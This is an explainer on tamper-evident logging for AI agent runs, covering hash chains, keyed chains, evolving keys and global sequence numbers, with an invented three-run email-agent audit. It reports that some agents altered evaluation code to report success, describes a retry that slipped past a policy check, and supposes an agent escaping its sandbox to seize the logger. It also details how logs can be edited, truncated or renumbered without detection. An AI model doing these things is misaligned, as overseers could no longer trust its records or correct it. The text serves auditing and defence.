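# Hash-chained and globally sequenced logs for AI agent runs

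## What an agent run log records and what an auditor checks

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works on a task in repeated steps, using tools such as an email account or a command line. An agent run is one execution of an agent on one task. Software called the harness sends the model its instructions, carries out the tool calls the model requests and usually writes the log, which holds one record for each action or event. The company that runs the agent, its operator, normally keeps the log and may have reason to edit it. Hash-chained and globally sequenced logs help an auditor, who checks the log without having witnessed the run, to detect such edits. A hash chain links each record to the one before it. A global sequence numbers the records of all runs in one series, so removing a run leaves a gap.

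People read these logs because the result of a run shows little about how the agent reached it. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, give the example of an agent that fixes a software bug. The agent may have understood the code or copied the finished patch from the project's history, and a benchmark that records only pass or fail would give it the same score either way.

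### The parts of a run log

Kirgis and colleagues divide a run into inputs, execution and outputs. The inputs are everything the agent has before it acts: the task, the tools and the standing instructions. Execution is a loop. The model produces text, usually containing a tool call, and the harness carries out the call and returns the result to the model for the next step, until a stop condition ends the loop. Some runs take a handful of calls and others take thousands of steps. The outputs are the final answer and its grade. The log should also contain the grader's input and the rules it applied, because grading also produces errors.

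Inspect, the evaluation framework of the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), has a type of record for each kind of event, according to its reference page *inspect_ai.event*. A model record holds the messages sent to the model, the tools on offer and the model's output. A tool record holds the function's name, arguments and result. An approval record holds the call under review, the approver's name and one of five decisions: approve, modify, reject, escalate or terminate. A score record holds the grade. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, a draft format meant to work across vendors, similarly describes a model call as one that either generates a response or requests a tool call.

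In an invented example, a company tests an email agent before selling it. The agent's task is to send a sales forecast to the finance team, and the company runs the test three times, as runs A, B and C. Each run leaves four records, twelve in all.

| Record | Run A | Run B | Run C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Model call | requests an email to finance | requests an email to an outside address | requests an email to finance |
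| 2. Approval | approve | approve | approve |
| 3. Tool call | email sent | email sent | email sent |
| 4. Score | pass | fail | pass |

The third record of run B might look like this:

```
run:        B
number:     3
tool:       send_email
arguments:  to = j.moss@outside.example
            attachment = forecast.pdf
result:     sent
```

A real record would also include a time and some identifiers. The tool, arguments and result make up the record's content, called the payload. The run name and number are in the envelope, which an auditor can see even when the company withholds the payload.

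A log's value to an auditor depends on the details it records. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a log that notes a database call but omits the query and the answer, so nobody can reconstruct the action. It also describes an agent that tries to send an email, runs into a policy check, rewrites the text and gets a person's approval on the second attempt. If the log contains only the email that was sent, an auditor cannot tell a clean run from a retry that got around the policy. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) makes a similar case for the history of a model and recommends recording approvals and waivers in the same ledger as the technical events.

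### Who writes the log and who could gain from changing it

*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined sixteen agent frameworks and found that the harness is the only writer of the record in all of them. So the log is normally one party's account of its own software, and that party has the most obvious reason to change it. The company in the example wants to sell its agent, and run B could make that harder. The company could change the address in record 3, or change the "fail" in record 4 to a "pass". Making the log append-only on the company's own servers gives limited protection because, as *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out, the auditor still has to trust the operator if the log is in the operator's own trust domain.

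Someone who breaks into the company's systems and misuses the agent will want to remove the traces, and so might an employee with write access to the database.

An agent with write access to its own log could presumably alter it. Kirgis and colleagues cite cases in which agents modified evaluation code so that it reported success regardless of what they had done. It therefore matters whether the agent's commands run in a sandbox, a closed-off environment from which they cannot reach the log.

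Many log edits are legitimate. UK AISI's *Log Files*, the part of the Inspect manual on logs, shows how to load a log, change it and write it back, for instance to correct a score after a bug in the grader. The function for editing scores keeps the old value and records the editor's name and reason. This is good practice among people who trust each other, but the edit history is in the same file as the score, so anyone who can rewrite the file can also rewrite the history.

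### Four questions about the records

Nian and colleagues list five things an auditor has to find out about an agent: what happened, in what context, whether it complied with policy, who was responsible, and whether the evidence can be trusted. They treat trust in the evidence as the foundation, since the other answers rest on the log. It helps to break that problem up:

1. Has anyone altered a record since the harness wrote it?
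2. Are the records in their original order?
3. Is any record missing?
4. Do the records describe what happened?

The order of records can determine whether an auditor finds a violation. If the company's policy requires approval before sending, an email sent an hour before its approval violates the policy, and swapping records 2 and 3 hides this without changing either payload.

A log has integrity if its records are unaltered and in order, as the harness wrote them, and it is complete if every event in question has a record. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) takes a similar distinction from the financial auditing standard ISA 315, which separates occurrence (recorded events happened) from completeness. In the paper's constructed teaching case, an agent log has signatures and a hash chain, and everything in it verifies. The log contains three external emails with attachments,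 but the mail gateway's own log shows four from the same account.

The fourth email has several possible explanations. The agent may have sent it by a route the harness did not record, somebody may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the shared account. Verification of the agent log cannot choose between them, because it concerns only the records in the auditor's hands. The integrity scale in *Auditable Agents* has the same limit: it runs from no protection through append-only and hash-chained logs to signed ones, and even at the top it gives no help with an action that nobody recorded. (Nian and colleagues measure coverage separately.)

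Records can also go missing without bad intent. UK AISI's fixes to Inspect include one that stops agent commands from bypassing transcript recording.

Even a complete log can contain false records. Suppose the harness in run B had sent the email to the outside address but recorded the finance team's address. No record would be altered, out of order or missing, so checks on the harness's own records might not reveal the error. The auditor needs an independent record, written by a party or component that the operator cannot alter. The gateway's delivery log would work if someone other than the operator ran the gateway.

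### Reporting only the favourable runs

Omitting run B is easier for the company than forging records. If it hands over only runs A and C and never mentions run B, the auditor gets eight genuine records, in order, with a score of two passes out of two, and each run looks complete. The claim "in our tests the agent wrote only to the finance team" is false, but the company has made it look true without editing any records.

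Publishing only selected runs can hide a high failure rate. If an agent misdirects an email in one run out of three, a tester who runs it twenty times and reports every run has about a 0.03% chance of seeing no failure, since (2/3)²⁰ ≈ 0.0003. A company that keeps going until it has twenty clean runs will need about thirty runs on average, and can then publish only the clean ones.

*GardenBench* (2026) reports, citing earlier work, that model providers often publish their own evaluations selectively. The best-documented case comes from Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard on which people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that the site let a few providers test many private variants of a model and publish only the best score. They counted 27 private variants from Meta in the run-up to its Llama 4 release.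 Several of the researchers disclose that they work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. Their evidence ends in April 2025. Their first recommendation was a completeness rule, under which every submitted score is published and none can be retracted.

*The Benchmark Trap* (2026) cites an interview in which Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, said that Llama 4's "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

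*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) found no statistically significant evidence that laboratories tune their models to published benchmarks or report results strategically. Its test estimates each model's ability from benchmarks on which some leading laboratory had published a result, estimates it again from benchmarks on which none had, and compares the two. Either practice should make the first estimate higher. The finding is a reason not to be quick to assume that most published scores are inflated. But a null result across many models could still miss a single company choosing among its own runs, so an auditor of that company needs some way to learn that run B took place.

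### What the operator wants to keep private

Operators have reasonable grounds for not publishing every record in full. Prompts can contain trade secrets, and an email agent's payloads contain other people's names, addresses and correspondence. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* notes that many of the records useful as evidence are sensitive. Developers can also choose not to record the content at all. AI SDK, a toolkit for building on language models, records inputs and outputs by default, but according to its documentation, developers can turn this off for privacy.

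Nian and colleagues prove that if a policy depends on a field that is absent from every relevant record, nobody can decide from the log whether the agent complied. For example, an auditor cannot check a ban on outside email if the log omits recipients' addresses. The auditor would like the address to be fixed when the email is logged, but revealed only if a dispute arises.

### Hash functions and signatures

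The basic tool for this is the cryptographic hash function, which turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length, the digest. SHA-256, a common choice, always gives 256 bits, or 64 hexadecimal digits. The same input always gives the same digest, and changing a single letter of the input gives one that looks unrelated. The glossary entry NIST's *Cryptographic hash function*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, compares the digest to a fingerprint and defines the properties that make it useful:

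- **Collision resistance.** Nobody can feasibly find two different inputs with the same digest.
- **Preimage resistance.** Given a randomly chosen digest, nobody can feasibly find an input that produces it.
- **Second-preimage resistance.** Given one input, nobody can feasibly find a different one with the same digest.

Collisions must exist, since there are more possible inputs than digests. Collision resistance is the claim that finding one takes too much work. For an ideal 256-bit hash function, brute force takes about 2¹²⁸ attempts to find a collision and about 2²⁵⁶ to find a preimage. Which property matters depends on who is cheating. An intruder who wants to replace run B after it has been logged, and can't change its digest, needs a second preimage, meaning a different record with the same digest. The company writes the record itself, so collision resistance is needed to stop it from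 preparing honest and harmless-looking versions in advance and searching for a pair that share a digest.

Preimage resistance keeps the content behind a digest private only if an outsider cannot guess that content. Anyone can hash a list of likely email addresses and compare the results with the digest, so commitments add a random value called a salt.

A digital signature adds a secret private key, which the signer holds, and a matching public key, which the signer publishes. The signer uses the private key to turn a message into a signature, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature fits that message and that key. According to NIST's entry *digital signature*, this provides evidence of where the data came from, evidence that nobody has changed it, and non-repudiation. *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)*, by Chen, Moody and colleagues, explains that non-repudiation means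 the recipient can show a third party that the claimed signer made the signature, so the signer cannot easily deny it later.

Signatures work well against an intruder who lacks the key, but much less well against the operator, who has it. The operator can change the address in run B, sign the new record and throw the old one away, and the signature will verify. Signatures expose the change only if an outsider already has the old signed version.

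Digests have the same weakness, and it is more obvious. Suppose the company stores each record *r* in a database with its digest *H*(*r*) in the next column, and an auditor recomputes the digest and compares the two. If the company replaces *r* with an edited record *r′* and overwrites the old digest with *H*(*r′*), the auditor's check still passes. Computing a digest takes no secret, so whoever can edit the record can also update the digest. The column will catch a failing disk or a careless edit, but it doesn't protect against a deliberate one.

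Linking the digests does not solve this if they all stay in the same database. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes an authorization system for agents with a chained audit table. It acknowledges that someone with enough privileges can rewrite the whole table, and that only an anchor outside the table would reveal the change. The system therefore makes its newest digest available to be stored elsewhere, such as in a storage bucket locked against changes.

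Once an outside party holds a digest of record 3, the company can no longer change that digest to match an altered record. To alter the record undetected, it would need a second version with the same digest. This method requires one digest per record, which means twelve for runs A, B and C and several thousand for a run of several thousand steps. With a hash chain, the outside party needs to hold only one digest for all the records.

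## How a hash chain protects the records of one run

One digest can stand for a whole run if each record's digest is part of the input to the next. When the harness writes record number `i`, it computes

```
h_i = H(run name ‖ i ‖ g_i ‖ c_i ‖ h_(i−1))
```

and stores `h_i` with the record. `H` is a hash function such as SHA-256, and ‖ means that the harness joins the values into one string. Apart from the run name, the inputs are:

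- `i`, the run number, which is the record's position within its own run, counting from 1;
- `g_i`, the global sequence number, which is its position among the records of all runs;
- `c_i`, the digest of the payload, or a commitment to it (a digest that also covers a secret salt);
- `h_(i−1)`, the digest of the record before.

The digest of the newest record is the head of the chain. The first record has no predecessor, so the harness needs a fixed start value for `h_0`, though its content hardly matters. *Constant-Size Cryptographic Evidence Structures for Regulated AI Workflows* (Kao, 2025) uses a string of zeros, and the prototype by Ojewale and colleagues uses the word "GENESIS".

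The hash input includes the run name because all runs share the same start value. Without the name, the company could relabel the four records of run C as run A, and every digest would still be correct. The name must also be unique. In *PCM* (2026), a protocol for messages between agents, clients choose their own run identifiers, which are unique only within one log and one customer's area. The protocol therefore checks that evidence comes from the right customer as well as the right run.

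Hashing `c_i` instead of the payload lets an auditor check the chain from the envelopes alone. It also lets the operator delete old payloads. *aiAuthZ* clears them at the end of a retention period, and its chain still verifies because the row digests cover only digests of the content. *Bounded Loops* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) instead hashes each stored line whole, including file paths and captured program output. The operator therefore has to remove anything sensitive before hashing and can never redact a finished log.

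### Changing the records of run A

Here is run A with its chain. The digests are invented and shortened to four digits.

| Run number | Global number | Payload | Payload digest | Previous digest | Digest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | model requests an email to finance | 5e1a | 0000 | 9b27 |
| 2 | 2 | approve | c40d | 9b27 | 31fe |
| 3 | 3 | email sent | 7a92 | 31fe | e865 |
| 4 | 4 | pass | 08bb | e865 | d41c |

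An auditor who receives this log makes four checks:

1. The run numbers start at 1 and go up by one.
2. Each record's previous digest equals the digest of the record before it.
3. The envelope, hashed again, gives the stored digest.
4. The payload, if the company has disclosed it, gives the stored payload digest.

Suppose someone at the company edits record 2 to replace the approver's name with a more senior person's. The new payload hashes to 6f13, but the envelope still contains c40d, so check 4 fails. If the editor updates the payload digest too, check 3 fails, because the envelope now hashes to 2a70 and the stored digest is 31fe. If the editor also replaces the stored digest, check 2 fails at record 3, which still contains 31fe. Repairing record 3 changes its digest and breaks the link to record 4. The editor can make the file consistent only by recomputing every digest and link from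 record 2 to the end, which changes the head from d41c.

*AuditWeave* (2026), an evidence log for AI-assisted work, makes checks 2 and 3 on every record and reports the record that fails. According to its description, this localizes the tampering. That is true of a careless edit, but an editor who recomputed the digests of records 2 and 3 and then stopped would move the failure to record 4, so an auditor should also treat the records before a break as suspect.

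If someone deletes record 2, the remaining records are numbered 1, 3 and 4, so check 1 fails. Check 2 also fails, because record 3 contains 31fe but the digest of record 1 is 9b27. Renumbering the later records would not hide the deletion, because the number is part of the hash input and check 3 would fail.

Swapping records 2 and 3 would make it look as if the agent had sent the email before the approval. Moving the two lines in the file isn't enough, because the auditor can sort them by number. The editor has to exchange the numbers, and then neither record hashes to its stored digest. The links are also wrong, because the email record would follow record 1 but still contain the digest of the approval.

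All these changes either fail a check or produce a new head. Any change that passes the checks and keeps the old head requires a hash collision. If two different lists of records both verify and both end in d41c, their last records have the same digest. If the hash inputs of those records differ, they are a collision. If the inputs are the same, the previous digests are also the same, and the comparison moves back one record. When the lists have the same length, the comparison must find a collision before it reaches the start. When their lengths differ, the last records have different run numbers, so their inputs are a collision. Changing a payload without changing its `c_i` would also require a collision.

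Kao proves a similar theorem for a chain without record numbers. The argument for lists of equal length is the same, but the argument for lists of unequal length is not fully rigorous. A longer chain could match a shorter one if a digest in the middle happened to be all zeros, like the start value. The input that produced this digest would be a preimage of the start value, not a collision. Nobody knows how to find such an input for SHA-256, but numbering the records avoids the problem.

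### Changes that pass the checks

If the company deletes record 4, the other three records still pass every check, and the head becomes e865. Ali, Delhibabu and Nelson (2026), in *BioFirewall*, a system that screens genome-editing plans, explain that every prefix of a valid chain is also a valid chain, so a log with its end cut off looks like a log that was always shorter. Cutting off the end of run B's log would remove the "fail", which is in the last record. Zhou (2026), in *CATP*, a tool for recording which agent actions a policy allowed, cut a log of 600 entries to 550 and to 350, and the chain alone could not reveal either cut.

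One partial remedy is for the harness to write a closing record at the end of each run that includes the number of records. A run without a closing record is visibly unfinished. Bhardwaj and colleagues get a similar effect from a manifest that lists the steps a run should contain, provided the attacker cannot change the manifest. But a crash also leaves a run unfinished, so the company could blame a missing closing record on a crash.

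The last record is also the easiest to edit. In *Bounded Loops*, the only digest in each record is that of the record before it, so no digest in the file covers the final record, which holds the verdict. The formula above stores a digest for every record, including the last, which catches a careless edit. But someone who deliberately changes "fail" to "pass" in record 4 of run B only has to recompute the payload digest and the record's own digest, because there are no later records to update.

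As with a column of separate digests, someone who can write to the whole file can change any record and recompute the rest. *Algebraic Semantics of Governed Execution* (2026) contains a formal theorem that a changed event makes its ledger entry invalid. The theorem assumes that the stored digest stays the same, which is exactly what an operator can change. (It also assumes a hash function with no collisions at all, and leaves real hash functions to later work.)

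If nobody outside the company has the head, then, the chain protects only against accidents and against people with limited access.

### Haber and Stornetta's linked timestamps

Hash linking comes from a timestamping system in which people outside the service held the links. In *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document*, Haber and Stornetta (1991) wanted a digital equivalent of the laboratory notebook, whose numbered, sewn-in pages make it hard to insert an entry later. A client sends the digest of a document to a timestamping service, which returns a signed certificate with a date, but the service might help a client cheat.

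Their solution was to number the certificates and link them. Certificate *n* contains the sequence number, the time, the client's identity and the document's digest. It also contains linking information, which consists of the time, client and digest of the previous request and a hash of that request's own linking information. After the next request, the service tells the client who received certificate *n* which client made that next request.

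The service cannot give a document a future date, because the certificate would have to include details of requests the service has not yet received. It cannot back-date a document either, because the document's digest would have to appear in the certificates that follow, which other clients already have. A suspicious challenger can ask the next client for a certificate, then the client after that, for as long as seems worthwhile. Haber and Stornetta say the one remaining fraud is a fake chain of certificates long enough that the challenger stops checking before reaching its end. They also point out that the constraint on dates does not depend on the signatures.

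An agent log has the same links but normally no other clients. If the company holds all four records of run A, it can produce a fake chain with four hash computations, and a checker has no next client to ask.

### Keyed chains and signatures

A keyed chain replaces the plain hash with a message authentication code (MAC), a short tag that nobody can compute without a secret key. Wu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Does Not Compose*, use one to protect an agent's long-term memory. The tag of each entry is

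```
h_j = HMAC_k(j ‖ e_j ‖ h_(j−1))
```

where `e_j` is the entry, `k` is the key and HMAC is a standard way to build a MAC from a hash function. An attacker who can write to the memory file but does not have the key cannot give a false entry a valid tag. Cutting off the end would still work, because the old tags remain valid, so Wu and colleagues also authenticate the length of the log at intervals.

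The protection depends on where the key is stored. The released version of BioFirewall signs its approvals with a development key held in the same process as the screening software. Ali and colleagues acknowledge that this protects only against changes by parties without access to that process, and they recommend a separate signing service or a hardware module. An agent harness that keeps its key in a configuration file beside the log has the same weakness.

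Another drawback of MACs for audits is that checking a tag requires the same key as making one. An auditor with the key could forge the log, so the tags prove little to a third party. Yavuz, Ning and Reiter criticize shared-key logging schemes for being unable to support public audits. Signatures support public audits but require more computation from the logger and the verifier.

A chain needs fewer signatures, because one signature on the head covers all the earlier records. In the scheme of *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026), a server signs the first record, which contains the session's identity and start time, and then signs the final link when the session closes. But until then, no signature covers the records in between.

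As with signatures on single records, neither method stops an operator that has the key. After changing record 3 of run B, the company can recompute the last two tags or sign the new head. But if an outsider has kept an earlier signed head for the completed run, the company cannot claim that the auditor forged it, as it could with a MAC.

### Schneier and Kelsey's evolving keys

An intruder who takes over the logging machine usually gets the key as well. Schneier and Kelsey (1998), in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, protect the records written before the break-in by changing the key after each one and erasing the old key. The logging machine shares a starting key, `A_0`, with a trusted machine elsewhere. To write entry `j`, it does the following:

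1. It derives an encryption key from `A_j` and the type of entry, and encrypts the entry.
2. It extends the hash chain: `Y_j = hash(Y_(j−1), encrypted entry, entry type)`.
3. It computes a MAC of `Y_j` with the key `A_j`.
4. It computes the next key, `A_(j+1) = hash("Increment Hash", A_j)`, and destroys `A_j`.

Anyone who has one key can easily compute the later ones, but computing an earlier key would require finding a preimage. The trusted machine has `A_0`, so it can compute every key and check the whole log. If an agent escapes its sandbox after entry 40 of a long run and takes over the logging process, it finds only the key for entry 41, so it cannot read or replace the first 40 entries. An attacker who arrives before the fourth step, while the old key is still in memory, can also forge the entry in progress.

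The intruder can still delete entries. Schneier and Kelsey note that no cryptographic method prevents this, and that their scheme only ensures that the trusted machine detects the deletion at the next contact. When the log ends normally, the logging machine writes a closing entry and destroys the last key. After that, nobody can shorten the log and close it again at an earlier point.

Entries written after the break-in have no protection, because the machine will log whatever the intruder wants. The earlier entries are protected, but the auditor may not know when the break-in happened, and so which entries to trust. An intruder who leaves the old log alone and keeps writing plausible entries may go unnoticed, and could stage a fake attack hours after the real one. Schneier and Kelsey expect a real system to log signs of an attack as it begins, so an intruder would have to delete entries to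 hide it. They also say that a machine with a fast and reliable connection to the trusted machine should send each entry there as it is written.

Evolving keys protect an honest operator from a later intruder, but they do much less for an auditor who distrusts the operator. If the company really has destroyed the keys for run B, it can no longer rewrite the run without the auditor noticing. However, the company had `A_0` at the start, and the auditor cannot check that it kept no copy. *Interesting bit of a quote* (Travis H., 2006), a post to a cryptography mailing list, reproduces an email in which Kelsey similarly warns that these logs work only if the logging machine is honest when it writes them.

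waxseal, a Python library for agent logs, offers this kind of key as an option and advises users to leave `A_0` with the verifier, away from the logging machine. Its documentation admits that Python cannot reliably wipe a key from memory, so a "destroyed" key might survive there for a while. Citing three vulnerabilities from 2023 in the sealed logs of systemd-journald, a Linux logging service, it also ties each seal to its position and compares it with digests recomputed from the log.

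### Fields the hash does not cover

A hash chain protects only the fields included in its hashes. TYPO3's *ADR-024* (2026), a design note from a web content management system, describes an audit log of access to stored secrets. Each entry's HMAC covered the entry's identifier, the secret's name, the action, the user, the time and the previous hash. It left out whether the access had succeeded, the reason, the error message and the network address. Anyone with sufficient database rights could therefore change the record of a refused access to show that it had succeeded, and the chain would still verify, even though the hashes were keyed.

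The developers fixed this by including the missing fields in the hash for new entries and labeling each entry with the version of the rule that applies to it. Old entries still verify under the old rule. The developers provide a tool for migrating them, but recomputing a hash over the missing fields protects only the values in the database on the day of the migration. Version labels also create a risk. If a verifier accepts an early, unkeyed rule for any entry, an attacker could relabel recent entries as early ones and recompute their hashes without the key.

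The formula for `h_i` doesn't include the time, so the harness has to put the time in the payload, where `c_i` covers it. Otherwise the company could edit a timestamp to make an approval given after the email appear to come before it, although the run numbers would still show the original order.

Zhou found a related error in the code that checks signed receipts. A receipt repeats some fields from the log entry it refers to, such as the decision, and the checker verified the signature without comparing all of these fields with the entry. Zhou used a test key to sign receipts that contradicted their entries, and the checker accepted five kinds of contradiction. It rejected the same receipts after Zhou added the missing comparisons.

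### Different records with the same hash input

The collision proof assumes that different records always produce different strings to hash. Joining the fields with nothing between them breaks this assumption. For example, record 12 of run "A" and record 2 of run "A1" both begin with "A12". *Canonicalization Failures as a Recurring Vulnerability Class* (2026) gives the example of "malle" followed by "ability", which is the same text as "mall" followed by "eability". Both pairs have the same digest, and producing this match requires no attack on SHA-256.

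A separator marks the boundaries between fields reliably only if it cannot occur inside a field. This is hard to guarantee without escaping, because an agent's payload may contain untrusted text. It is simpler to write the length of each field before its content. *CA-less Mutual Co-Signing of Documents over a Unidirectional Visual Channel* (2026) shows that with this encoding two different lists of fields never produce the same string, whereas escaping guarantees this only for a restricted set of inputs.

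Information can also be lost before the hashing starts. Zhou's tool has an adapter for OpenAI's coding agent Codex that joins the parts of a command with spaces. A command to delete one file called "old report" then looks the same as a command to delete two files called "old" and "report", so both have the same commitment in the log and no later check can distinguish them. Zhou does not claim that anyone has exploited this.

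### False alarms

JSON, the text format many agent logs use, causes the opposite problem because the same record can be written in several valid ways. The order of the fields, the spacing and the encoding of accented letters can all vary. If the auditor's software reads a record and writes it out again slightly differently, the digest will not match, and an untouched log will appear altered.

Most designs deal with this by allowing only one way to write each record. *Traceable World State* (2026), a logging format for robots, sorts the field names, removes unnecessary spaces, encodes text as UTF-8 and rejects values such as infinity. *PCM* adopts RFC 8785, a published standard for the same purpose. Bhardwaj and colleagues avoid the problem by hashing the exact bytes on disk, so the auditor never has to write the record out again. They say a verifier then takes about ten lines of code in any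 language with SHA-256 and a JSON parser.

Software updates can also cause false alarms. According to waxseal's documentation, one production system added fields to its hash without recording which rule applied to which entry, and every old entry then failed verification. To prevent this, waxseal stores with each entry a fingerprint of the rule used to hash it. If the verifier does not recognize the fingerprint, it reports the entry as unverifiable rather than broken. An auditor should not count this as a pass, since an attacker could put an unknown fingerprint on an altered entry. Bhardwaj and colleagues' verifier returns an error whenever it cannot complete a check, and it reports a half-written last line separately, as a sign of an interrupted run.

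An agent may also make several tool calls at once. If two parts of the harness read the same head and each write a record after it, both records contain the same previous digest, so the chain is inconsistent even though nobody has tampered with it. *enclawed* (2026), a security layer for AI assistants, prevents this by queuing all writes. Zhou's tool uses a lock, and twenty simultaneous calls produced a single valid chain with all twenty entries.

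## How global sequence numbers expose missing runs and changed order

If each run has its own hash chain and nothing connects the chains, an auditor cannot discover that a whole run is missing. Suppose the company hands over the logs of runs A and C and calls them the complete test. In each log, the records are numbered from 1 without gaps and link correctly up to the last one. No field in either log depends on run B, so the two files would be the same if run B had never happened, and no check on them can show whether it did.

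Signing each run doesn't show whether a researcher has left out other runs. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* describes a researcher who repeats an experiment many times, obtains a signed record of every attempt and submits only the best one. To prevent this, it proposes "run anchoring", in which the signing service registers every run when it ends, including runs that failed or stopped early. The final record then shows how many runs took place and how many the researcher kept. A global sequence gives a similar count for individual records.

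### Twelve records in one series

A component called the sequencer gives each record its global number when the record arrives. In the earlier table, run A had global numbers 1 to 4, as if it had run alone. Now suppose that the company starts all three runs at about the same time, so that their records are interleaved:

| Global number | Run | Run number | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 1 | model requests an email to finance |
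| 2 | A | 2 | approve |
| 3 | B | 1 | model requests an email to an outside address |
| 4 | B | 2 | approve |
| 5 | A | 3 | email sent |
| 6 | C | 1 | model requests an email to finance |
| 7 | B | 3 | email sent |
| 8 | B | 4 | fail |
| 9 | A | 4 | pass |
| 10 | C | 2 | approve |
| 11 | C | 3 | email sent |
| 12 | C | 4 | pass |

If the company submits only runs A and C, both chains still verify. But when the auditor sorts the records by global number, the series goes 1, 2, 5, 6, 9, 10, 11, 12, so 3, 4, 7 and 8 are missing. Counting is a faster way to find that four are missing, since the highest number is 12 but there are only eight records. The auditor does not know what the missing records contain, or even whether they all belong to one run, but can now ask the company for them.

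The company can pass this check without revealing the content of run B by handing over all twelve envelopes and withholding any payloads it chooses. The auditor then confirms that every number from 1 to 12 appears exactly once, and sees from the envelopes that run B took place and left four records. The auditor still doesn't know whether the agent failed in run B, but the company can no longer claim that there were only two runs.

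Global numbers also give the order of events in different runs. Suppose the company admits that run B failed, but says it then corrected the agent's instructions and started run C. Run B's "fail" is record 8 and run C's first record is number 6, so run C had already begun when run B failed. Run numbers don't show this order, and timestamps can be unreliable because different machines' clocks may disagree.

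### Removing records without leaving a gap

An auditor who receives only run A sees that numbers 3, 4, 6, 7 and 8 are missing but cannot tell why. They might belong to a failed test that the company is hiding, or to unrelated work for another customer. Number 6 belongs to run C and the others to run B, but run A's log doesn't show this. To find out, the auditor needs the envelopes of all the other records in the series, or a report from someone who has checked them.

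Removing the most recent records leaves no gap. If the company drops records 10 to 12, the remaining numbers still run from 1 to 9. Run C then consists of a single model call and looks like an interrupted run. A single run's chain has the same weakness, but the missing end of a global series can contain whole runs. If the company had tested one run at a time, with run B last, run B would have had numbers 9 to 12, and deleting it would have left two complete runs. The company could also delete each failed run as soon as it ended and let the next run reuse its numbers.

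An auditor can detect that entries were cut from the end of a log only if someone outside the company has kept a sequence number or digest that covers some of the removed entries. In Zhou's test with a 600-entry log, an auditor who held a digest of the first 400 entries could detect a cut to 350 entries but not a cut to 550.

The company can also remove run B from the middle and renumber everything else. Run A's numbers become 1, 2, 3 and 5, and run C's become 4, 6, 7 and 8. Because the global number is part of the hash input, the company must recompute the digests of run A from its third record on, and all of run C's. After these six hash computations, the eight remaining records pass every check. An outsider who had noted that the log once contained twelve records would catch the change, as would one who had kept the final head of run A or run C. A head of run A from just after its second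 record would not reveal the change, because the first two records keep their numbers and digests.

*Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) describes a logging program for agents on personal computers that has the same limitation. An agent cannot alter the log through the program, but a user with full control of the machine can stop the program, edit the stored records and rebuild the structure that protects them. Zhang places this attack outside the design's threat model, but it is the main threat when a company keeps its own log.

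Finally, the company can keep every record but change the order. Swapping numbers 5 and 6 would make it look as if run C started before the agent in run A sent its email. The numbers within each run would still increase, so if the log stored the global number without hashing it, the altered log would pass every check. If the number is part of the hash input, both altered records fail, and the company has to recompute both chains from those records onward. To support the story about the corrected instructions, it would have to change the number of run C's first record from 6 to 8, lower the numbers of run B's last two records by one, and recompute the affected digests in both runs.

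A draft internet standard by Emirdag (2026), *AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT*, puts the sequence number in a signed header but leaves it out of the chain hash. This omission matters little in Emirdag's design, because the number counts records within a single chain, and the links already determine their order. It matters more for a global number spread over many run chains, because the links don't determine the order of records in different chains.

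### A plain counter and a second chain

So far the global number has been a plain counter whose values the run chains protect. Its main weakness is that the company can replace a whole run. It can invent a new run B in which the agent writes to the finance team and passes, and give the invented records numbers 3, 4, 7 and 8. The series still has all twelve records, and the digests of runs A and C don't change because they don't depend on run B. An outsider would need the original run B's head to notice, so somebody would have to store a head for every run.

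A second chain over all the records solves this. For each record, the sequencer computes

```
q_n = H(n ‖ d_n ‖ q_prev)
```

where `n` is the global number, `d_n` is the record's digest in its run chain and `q_prev` is the global digest of the record written just before it, in whichever run. The global digest of record 5, in run A, depends on that of record 4, in run B. Replacing run B now changes the global digest of record 3 and of every later record. Any single global digest from that point on, in the hands of an outsider, is enough to expose the replacement.

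The second chain also helps to explain gaps. *aiAuthZ* keeps one ordered chain over all its decisions, and its verifier reports a missing number, a wrong link and a wrong record digest as different errors. The combination is informative. If records 3 and 4 existed and somebody deleted them, record 5 still contains the global digest of record 4, and the link is broken. If the sequencer skipped numbers 3 and 4 without ever writing records for them, record 5 links correctly to record 2. A plain counter shows the same gap in both cases. (An operator who recomputes the later part of the chain can of course turn the deletion into an apparent skip.)

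Run chains are still useful alongside a global chain when an auditor is entitled to see only one run. Checking run A through the global chain up to record 9 requires the digests of the five intervening records from other runs, and on a busy system there might be thousands. The auditor needs only four envelopes to check run A's own chain. The run numbers also show that none of run A's earlier records is missing, which the global numbers can't show unless the auditor knows which gaps belong to other runs.

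Zhang's program uses a Merkle tree instead of a chain. It hashes each record, then hashes the results in pairs until one digest remains. Proving that a record is in a log of 10,000 records takes 14 digests, or 448 bytes. The proof does not show that the auditor has every record of that run, so run numbers are still necessary.

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) combines the two structures. The recorder chains individual records and groups them into batches called epochs. It builds a tree over each epoch and includes the previous epoch's digest in the next one. If somebody deletes an entire epoch, the next epoch contains a digest that matches no remaining epoch in the log.

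### Numbering concurrent runs

The simplest sequencer is one process that handles records one at a time. Each run's harness sends its records to this process, which assigns each record the next number, computes the digests, stores the record and confirms the number to the harness. Zhang calls this component the sole committer. Because every record passes through it, machines don't have to agree on an order among themselves.

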